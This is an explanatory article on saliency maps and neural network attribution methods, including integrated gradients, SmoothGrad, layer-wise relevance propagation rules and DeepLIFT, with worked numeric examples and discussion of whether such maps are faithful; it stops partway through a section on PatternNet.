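# Saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation: how neural network attribution works and what sanity checks have shown

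## Attribution maps, gradients and what the maps are said to show

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output of a machine learning model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores are displayed as a second image, called a saliency map, in which bright areas mark the pixels with high scores. These methods spread in the 2010s along with deep neural networks, which have too many weights for anyone to work out by reading them why a network labeled a particular photograph "gazelle". Researchers have since applied the methods to text, molecules and loan applications.

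A classifier of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that come in by a matrix of weights W, adds a set of constants b (the biases) and, except at the end, applies an activation function. The usual one is the ReLU, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with three layers is

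f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the input and φ the activation function. Convolutional layers, the standard kind for images, fit the same formula, since a convolution amounts to a matrix multiplication on a rearranged image. The last layer puts out one raw score per class, the logit, and a further step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Most attribution methods start from a class's logit, its raw score, rather than its probability, which can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores for this reason when they generated pictures typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and the same reasoning applies to maps. An attribution method is a function that takes an input, a model and a class and returns one score per input feature. The class is an input because one photograph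 can hold both a monkey and a spoon, and the map for "monkey" should differ from the map for "spoon". Below, S(x) is the logit of the class being explained and xᵢ is the i-th feature.

### Sensitivity and contribution

People interpret such scores as measuring either sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the feature changed a little, and contribution is how much of the output the feature accounts for. In the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the sensitivities are the weights w₁ and w₂, whatever the input, while the contributions are the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂.

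*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) applies this formula to investments. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. An extra dollar yields 1.05 dollars in the first and 10 in the second, so the second is the better place for the next dollar. But the first accounts for 105,000 of the predicted 115,000 dollars, and the second for only 10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, but its own total shows that this is a mistake.) The second investment therefore ranks higher by return on an extra dollar and the first by contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, concluded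 that methods of the two kinds should be compared separately.

Contribution also has to be measured against a point of comparison, which sensitivity does not need. The 105,000 dollars are a contribution relative to having invested nothing. It is much less obvious what "nothing" would be for a photograph, so methods that measure contribution have to choose a reference input, called the baseline.

### Four ways of using the gradient

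The plain gradient is the oldest of the four and the simplest. Near a given image x₀, Simonyan and colleagues approximated the logit by a linear function, S(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels:

w = ∂S/∂x, taken at x₀

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, gives all of these in a single backward pass. For the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, in colour images, kept the largest value across the three channels. The map highlights the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object.

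They tested the maps in the 2013 localisation contest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using them to separate each object from the background and draw a box around it. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, without any boxes. So gradients carry information about where objects are. A localisation contest does not test whether the network based its decision on the marked pixels.

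Taking the absolute value of the gradient removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it still gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. Their explanation was that a ball has a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset.

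Saturation is a more serious problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrated it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network of one variable and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. The same thing happens inside larger networks. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, but Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Not Just A Black Box* that an inactive ReLU can still carry information.

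Shrikumar and colleagues also described the product of gradient and input, which gives feature i the score

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a first-order estimate of how much the output changes because a feature has its present value instead of zero. For a linear model, the product equals the feature's contribution exactly. On images it makes maps crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues warned that some of this crispness may come from the photograph, because a sharp edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Where black is coded as 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score zero.

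Multiplying the input by the gradient also does not fix saturation in the example above, since 2 × 0 is still 0. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which made randomisation tests of these methods widely known, nevertheless lists this multiplication as a possible remedy.

Integrated gradients does deal with the example. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline x′, often a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of feature i is

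(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient of the saturated function is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, equal to the full rise in the output. In general, the scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking the total score against the difference in output.

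For a linear model, the gradient is w everywhere on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so integrated gradients reduces to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ. Adebayo and colleagues give half that amount in their discussion of linear models because their integral contains an extra factor of α. This is an error, since completeness requires the scores to add up to the full difference in output between x and x′, and the halved scores would add up to only half of it. The paper's general definition is correct.

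A pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline the black ball again scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a baseline of random noise would also show no object, but they prefer black partly because the maps may come out cleaner.

SmoothGrad is meant for a different complaint, that gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image for no apparent reason. Smilkov and colleagues suspected the derivatives themselves. They moved an image along a line so short that its two ends looked the same to a person, and the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely on the way. Their method averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise gₖ:

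(1/n) × Σₖ ∂S(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" describes a way to reduce speckle in saliency maps by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Judged by eye, the maps were best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they hardly changed beyond about 50 copies. The paper acknowledges that the speckle might be accurate, because the network could depend on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would make the map look better but be less accurate. The method was evaluated by looking at 200 images, which cannot determine whether the speckle is noise or reflects how the network works.

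The four methods give these scores on the two small examples, with a baseline of zero:

| Method | Investments (first, second) | Saturated function at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.05, 10 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000, 10,000 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105,000, 10,000 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.05, 10 | close to 0 if the noise is small |

### What people use the maps for

Debugging has produced the most concrete successes. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target, and noticed that several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was a fault in the architecture, which had not fully combined the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. They also found that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question in a network that sorts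 questions by the type of answer they need.

In the best-known example of a spurious cue, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) recounts how explanations exposed this after the organisers and participants of the challenge that supplied the photographs had overlooked the watermarks for years. In both this case and the molecule case, the map gave a hint that people could confirm without it, by looking through the photographs or reading the network's design.

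Justifying a decision is a harder use, because often nobody makes a second check. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed showing doctors which parts of a retinal scan led a network to its grade for diabetic eye disease. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must by law state their principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate those reasons with attribution methods. If the map is wrong, it gives someone a false reason that they have little means of detecting.

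Lending decisions also show why it matters which quantity a score measures. A lender's reasons for refusing a loan seem to describe how much each feature contributed to the decision, but an applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know how the output would respond. In the saturated example, integrated gradients gives x a score of 1, yet raising x further has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for neural networks in general, a positive score from integrated gradients does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output.

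### Why there is usually no correct map

All these uses require faithfulness, which is how accurately a map reflects what the model used to produce its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either without the other.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no known correct map to compare against. Image collections have labels for what each picture shows, but not for which pixels a trained network relied on. Wang and colleagues observe that the problem is also mathematically underdetermined, with many unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them. An image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 scores, but completeness supplies one equation.

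Even a simple function may have no single correct attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. A rule from game theory that switches the features on one at a time and averages over both orders assigns ½ to each. The researchers call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

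The two features act jointly, and a single score per feature cannot represent that. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this limitation for a group of methods that includes gradient times input and integrated gradients. For the scores in every subset of features to add up to the effect of removing that subset, the model must behave linearly.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that asking which of two differing maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what importance means. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which explanations of the same prediction differed widely, with a median rank correlation between two explanations below 0.5. Their conclusion seems right where methods define contribution differently, but a map can still be unacceptable if it fails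 to meet its own definition or does not depend on the trained network at all.

Without a reference, it is also hard to tell where an error comes from. If a map for a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath, the method may be wrong, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies. Integrated gradients produced such a map, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to distrust tests that count how many highlighted pixels fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Such tests give a faithful map a lower score whenever the network uses the background.

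Judging maps by eye has the same weakness. Ancona and colleagues note that people prefer maps that match their expectations. A method that accurately shows a network's unexpected behavior will therefore be rated worse. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. Even an edge detector, which uses no neural network, can produce images that people could mistake for explanations.

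Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking maps, even though the maps would contain no information about how the model works. So an explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge mistakes for the real reasons a model predicted that a defendant will reoffend.

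*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training methods that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts such as spurious background cues. Models with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible maps.

Researchers are left to test maps indirectly and to expect degrees of faithfulness, since Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three published indirect measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

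## Guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all send true derivatives backward through the network. Other methods, usually called modified backpropagation, also use a backward pass but replace the derivative with another quantity at some layers. Two rules that are both called layer-wise relevance propagation can differ in the quantity they use, and so assign scores of opposite sign to the same feature.

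### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

The earliest of these methods were meant for examining hidden neurons. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a DeconvNet to show what pattern in a photograph had activated a given neuron. The DeconvNet sets all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero and carries the remaining one back to the pixels. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so the forward pass records where each maximum was, and the backward pass returns the signal to that place. A ReLU then removes negative values from the signal, because activations inside the network are never negative and a valid reconstruction of them should not be either. Transposed copies of the filters then carry the signal to the layer below.

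Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that almost all of this is ordinary backpropagation, and that only the treatment of the ReLU differs. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU in the forward pass and g the signal that reaches its output in the backward pass. The signal that continues downward is then

- gradient: g if z > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: g if g > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: g if both z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

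Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), after training a network without max-pooling. DeconvNet had no recorded pooling positions to use in this network, and it produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation adds the condition z > 0, which makes the backward pass depend on the image again, because the image determines which ReLUs are active. Springenberg and colleagues judged by eye that the new pictures were sharper and looked equally good with and without recorded positions. They also noted that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. Guided backpropagation can modify every ReLU in the network or only those in the convolutional layers, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried both.

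A small network shows what the extra condition removes. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

and for the input (2, 1) these give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3. Suppose the output is h₂ − h₁. Around this input it equals 2x₂, so the gradient is (0, 2) and x₁ has no effect. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at h₁ and returns (1, 1), which puts x₁ level with x₂.

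Springenberg and colleagues deliberately blocked negative signals because they come from neurons that lower the activation being visualized. This makes sense for showing what excites a neuron, but it is much less suitable for explaining a logit, which also depends on evidence against the class.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation shares out a logit

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from contributions instead of derivatives. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the output neuron begins with a relevance equal to its logit. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, and a neuron's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from above. If nothing goes missing on the way, every layer holds the same total:

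S(x) = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by this conservation requirement, which many formulas meet, and showed that it is too weak by itself. In a linear model, for example, dividing the output among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each term would satisfy the requirement. But every feature would then get the same sign as the output, so none could count against a class, which they considered unrealistic for many classification problems.

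Their basic rule divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its connection to neuron j has weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. With zⱼ as the sum of all contributions to j, including the bias, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The rule does not use the derivative of the activation function, so it also works for activation functions that are not differentiable. A ReLU that outputs zero contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance.

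Suppose the small network now has two logits, A = 2h₁ + h₂ = 5 and B = h₁ + 2h₂ = 7. The calculation for A follows.

1. The output starts with relevance 5. Its contributions are 2 from h₁ and 3 from h₂, so these neurons receive 2 and 3.
2. The contributions to h₁ are 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1. The relevance of 2 splits into 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.
3. The contributions to h₂ are 2 and 1, which sum to 3. The relevance of 3 splits into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.
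4. In total, x₁ has 6 and x₂ has −1, which add up to 5.

The same steps for B give (6, 1). The signs of the x₂ scores match the effect of setting x₂ to zero, which raises A from 5 to 6 and lowers B from 7 to 6.

Signed scores also make sense on handwritten digits, where Bach and colleagues found that the blank space at the top of a "4" counts for "4" and against "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there. They had coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1 so that both could count as evidence. With white coded as 0, the blank pixels would have scored zero under the basic rule. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) groups LRP with gradient times input as methods with an implicit baseline, because the method itself fixes the point of comparison.

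LRP computes relevance scores for hidden neurons as it works back to the input. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used these scores to separate one map into several. They passed only a chosen channel's relevance back to the image. For a photograph of a dog, the resulting map can show where the network detected what they interpreted as fur.

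### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

For ReLU networks, the basic rule turns out to be a known method in another form. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the logit itself and the derivative is 1. For the layer below, the basic rule gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (aⱼ / zⱼ) × ∂S/∂aⱼ

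The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is the neuron's output divided by its input. For a ReLU it is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, which is the derivative of the ReLU. The sum is therefore the chain rule for ∂S/∂aᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ. Repeating the step down to the input gives gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved this for the basic rule with a negligible stabilising term, and credit Shrikumar and colleagues with an earlier proof. In the small network, the gradients of A and B are (3, −1) and (3, 1). Multiplying these by the input (2, 1) gives (6, −1) and (6, 1), as before.

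Without biases, the scores add up to the logit. With biases, the equality with gradient times input still holds as long as zⱼ includes the bias, but the biases then take a share of the relevance, and the pixel scores add up to only the remainder. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured this share on 200 photographs with VGG-16, a widely used image classifier from 2014. On average, 92% of the logit went to the biases, leaving 8% for the pixel map.

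The basic rule also inherits the saturation problem: in the earlier one-variable example, x gets no relevance at x = 2.

Any assessment of LRP therefore has to specify which rule it covers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) criticize modified backpropagation methods, including other LRP rules, but exempt the basic rule because they treat it as a gradient method.

The equivalence holds only for some activation functions. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoid or softplus activations, whose output is not zero when the input is zero, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ can become extremely large and the scores concentrate on a few features. Gibaru and Nyiri also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 classifier that uses a smoother function called GELU, and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the basic rule and gradient times input.

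### The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules

When positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares zᵢⱼ/zⱼ become very large, with opposite signs. The other rules all limit this effect.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign that moves it away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance, especially at neurons whose contributions have a small sum. With ε = 1 in the small network, h₁ passes on half of the relevance it receives and h₂ passes on three quarters. On an ImageNet classifier, Bach and colleagues saw the finest detail and the most negative evidence at ε = 0.01. At ε = 100 the maps were coarser and had fewer negative scores.

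The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation that is now common, it reads

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. Bach and colleagues wrote α + β = 1 with a negative β, so their setting of 2 and −1 is α = 2, β = 1 here.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the second term and gives the positive-only rule, also written as z⁺. For logit A, all of h₁'s relevance now goes to x₁, and the result is (4, 1). For B, it is (5, 2). Input x₂ appears to support both classes, although it counts against A at this input. Under this rule, no feature can get a negative score for a positive logit, an outcome Bach and colleagues had objected to in their linear example.

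Gibaru and Nyiri found that when β is not zero, the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only at neurons that have contributions of both signs. At a neuron with only positive contributions, implementations drop the empty negative term, and α = 2 then doubles the relevance. In the small network this happens at the output and again at h₂, so the logit of 5 produces scores of (16, 0). Gibaru and Nyiri's fix gives all the relevance to whichever sign is present. This changes the scores to (6, −1), which match those from the basic rule only because the contributions to h₁ happen to be 2 and −1.

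Montavon and colleagues later added the gamma rule, which strengthens positive weights without discarding negative ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

At γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. The score of x₂ for logit A is 1 − 2/(1 + 2γ), which is negative below γ = 0.5 and positive above it. The user's choice of γ therefore determines whether x₂ counts for or against the class.

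| Rule | Scores for A = 5 | Scores for B = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, −1 | 6, 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.92, −0.21 | 3.50, 0.88 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, repaired | 6, −1 | 6, 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.67, 0.33 | 5.33, 1.67 |
| Positive-only | 4, 1 | 5, 2 |

### The Deep Taylor argument for the positive-only rule

The positive-only rule does have a theoretical argument behind it, the Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017. It grew out of an idea in the original LRP paper. Bach and colleagues had proposed choosing an input x̃ at which the classifier's score is zero, called a root point, and approximating the score from there:

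S(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term in the Taylor expansion is one feature's score relative to a point where the classifier is undecided. Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time because a single neuron's root point, where its output is zero, is easy to find.

The neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has the value 1 at the input (2, 1), and its value is zero wherever x₁ = x₂. Three of these root points lead to three different rules:

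| Root point | How to reach it from (2, 1) | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Shrink only the inputs with positive weights | 1, 0 | Positive-only |
| (1.5, 1.5) | Go to the nearest root | ½, ½ | Shares proportional to squared weights |
| (0, 0) | Set everything to zero | 2, −1 | Basic |

All three expansions are exact and add up to 1, so the rule depends on the choice of root. According to Sixt and colleagues, Deep Taylor uses the positive-only rule for layers that follow a ReLU, the squared-weight rule for inputs that can take any value, and a further rule for inputs with known bounds, such as pixels. Its designers chose the last two so that relevance would never be negative. The squared-weight rule then assigns x₂ half of the activation of h₁, even though x₂ reduces that activation.

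Ancona and colleagues objected to this restriction. Deep Taylor assumes that the input contains no negative evidence, but they found such evidence in their experiments, where removing pixels with negative scores increased the output.

Stacking the expansions is also a problem, because the derivation treats a hidden neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by a constant. Under the basic rule, that factor is the gradient, which stays constant while the same ReLUs are active. Gibaru and Nyiri's formulas show that under the positive-only rule, the factor changes with the input even when the active ReLUs stay the same. The argument is therefore only approximate in a deep network, and I would not use it as a reason to prefer positive-only maps.

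### Different rules in different layers

Practitioners often combine rules, which is called composite LRP. Montavon and colleagues recommended the basic rule near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle and the gamma rule in the lower layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used a simpler combination to explain classifiers of tissue images, with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The idea is to keep both positive and negative evidence where the network separates the classes, and to suppress noise in the lower layers.

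A composite can still hide evidence against a class. If we apply the basic, signed rule at the output of the small network and the positive-only rule below it, the attribution for logit A is again (4, 1), because the cancellation happens at h₁, where the positive-only rule applies.

Gibaru and Nyiri recast LRP in a way that makes it easier to see what choosing a rule involves. They treat relevance as a quantity that flows from the logit to the inputs along the network's connections, and they use a reference that assigns each connection a number based on the forward pass. Among all flows that conserve relevance at every hidden neuron, they select the one whose split at each neuron differs least from the reference. This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. Using the signed contributions as the reference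 gives the basic rule, using only the positive parts gives the positive-only rule, and using a weighted mixture gives alpha-beta.

The smallest possible difference is always zero, because the flow can copy the reference's proportions. The theorem therefore doesn't justify any particular rule, and Gibaru and Nyiri say it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. But it does show that conservation can't be used to choose between the rules, because a suitable flow conserves relevance for any reference.

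They compared the rules on VGG-16. To test faithfulness, they blurred square patches of each photograph, once starting from the most relevant patches and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A random map scored about zero. They also compared each map with the map for the network's second-ranked class.

| Rule | Logit left to biases | Negative relevance in the map | Blurring test | Rank correlation with second class's map |
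|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Positive-only | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, repaired | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 1.00 |

The two rules that did best in the blurring test ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. Their maps can show where the object is, but they give almost no information about why the network preferred one class to the other. Sixt and colleagues proved that the positive-only rule tends toward this result as the number of layers grows. The basic rule responded more to the class but did barely better than a random map in the blurring test, partly because the test uses patches, and the rule's positive and negative scores largely cancel within a patch.

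The basic rule is also less stable than the positive-only rule and two variants of alpha-beta. Noise too faint to see changed its maps by 1.5%, compared with 0.06 to 0.11% for the other three. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, however, the positive-only rule lost 45% of the logit in the median photograph. Some of the network's neurons add up two negative contributions, so the rule has no positive contributions to share relevance among.

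### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in its full form in 2017, uses differences instead of derivatives. The user chooses a reference input, such as a black image or a blurred copy of the photograph, which has the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. DeepLIFT runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron's activation differs from its reference value. It then shares out the difference between the two logits, S(x) − S(x′), instead of the logit itself.

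In a linear layer, each input's share is its own difference multiplied by the weight. At an activation function φ, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input:

(φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′)

This handles the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). With an input of 2 and a reference of 0, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is ½. Multiplying it by the difference of 2 in x gives x a score of 1, the same score as integrated gradients gives.

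Ancona and colleagues explain why DeepLIFT is close to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network, while DeepLIFT uses the average gradient of each activation function separately and multiplies these together. The chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients, so DeepLIFT is an approximation of integrated gradients, but it needs only one backward pass. In most of their experiments, the two methods agreed closely. DeepLIFT also coincides with the basic LRP rule when the reference is zero, the network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero.

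DeepLIFT and LRP have trouble with networks that multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), for which DeepLIFT's Rescale scores no longer add up to the difference in output. Gated recurrent networks multiply activations, and DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results on the one Ancona and colleagues tested. Attention layers in transformers also multiply activations, and LRP needs additional rules for them.

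DeepLIFT differs most from the positive-only rule in its handling of negative contributions. It keeps the positive and negative parts of each difference apart, but lets them feed into each other. Sixt and colleagues write the rule for the positive part, for neurons whose activation is above the reference, as

r⁺ (this layer) = W⁺ᵀ r⁺ (layer above) + W⁻ᵀ r⁻ (layer above)

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. A rise in an input with a negative weight pushes the neuron above it down, so the score of that rise has to come from the neuron's negative part. In the small network with a reference of zero, x₂ contributes −1 to h₁. The positive-only rule drops this contribution. DeepLIFT keeps it in the negative part of h₁, and the Rescale rule returns −2 to x₂ along that path. The final scores for A are (6, −1).

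RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's alternative to Rescale, switches on the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input in both orders and averages the effects. The positive part of h₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it gets 1.5, and the negative part gets −0.5. The scores for A become (5, 0). x₂ scores zero because it lowers A by 1 when x₁ is present and raises A by 1 when x₁ is zero, and these effects average to zero.

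To test whether DeepLIFT's mixing of positive and negative parts mattered, Sixt and colleagues removed it, applying positive weights only to the positive part and negative weights only to the negative part. This version lost information about the network's later layers, as the positive-only rule does. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only the original DeepLIFT kept that information.

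## PatternNet and PatternAttribution

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) found that existing methods fail even on a linear model, where one can work out by hand which inputs carry the information. They proposed learning the root points of Deep Taylor decomposition from data instead of fixing them by a rule.

### Signal and distractor

Their example has two inputs. The quantity y, which the model should recover, appears only in the first. Random noise e, which is independent of y, appears in both:

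x = (1, 0)y + (1, 1)e

The two inputs are x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, where y is the target and e is noise. The signal is (1, 0)y and the distractor is (1, 1)e. A linear model recovers y exactly with the weights w = (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = y. The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, although x₂ alone contains no information about y, because the model needs x₂ to subtract the noise from x₁.

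The distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If the distractor pointed along (1, 2), the weights would have to be (1, −½), even though the signal had not moved. If instead the signal moved to the second input, the weights would become (−1, 1), and a map of absolute gradients would mark both inputs equally, as it did when the signal was in the first input. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the weights alone cannot show where the signal is.

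Methods that multiply by the input do no better. In the table, both inputs have y = 1 and differ only in the noise:

| Method | x = (3, 2), e = 2 | x = (−1, −2), e = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Basic LRP rule, integrated gradients from zero | 3, −2 | −1, 2 |
| Squared-weight rule | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Positive-only rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Signal alone | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

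The positive-only rule finds the right input in the first case, but only because of the sign of the noise.

If every input has its own independent noise of equal strength, no choice of weights can cancel the noise, so the best weights point along the signal. The objection therefore matters for a deep network only if its neurons receive structured noise that weights can cancel, and whether they do has to be tested.

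### Estimating the signal

Take one neuron with weights w and output y = wᵀx, before any ReLU. A signal estimator S(x) picks out the part of x that counts as signal. It should at least account for the whole output, so that wᵀS(x) = y, but almost any direction u can be scaled to satisfy this. Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a second requirement: what remains after removing the signal should contain no information about the output. They score an estimator by

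ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x)))

where v is the linear readout that best predicts the output from the remainder. A score of 1 means that no linear readout can predict it at all.

For a perfect score, the remainder must have zero covariance with y, which means cov(x, y) = cov(S(x), y). The simplest estimator assumes that the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = a × y. Substituting this gives cov(x, y) = a × var(y), and so

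a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

The vector a is the neuron's pattern. In the example, cov(x₁, y) equals var(y) and cov(x₂, y) is zero, so the formula gives the correct pattern, (1, 0). Neuroimaging researchers had already used the same formula to interpret linear models of brain recordings.

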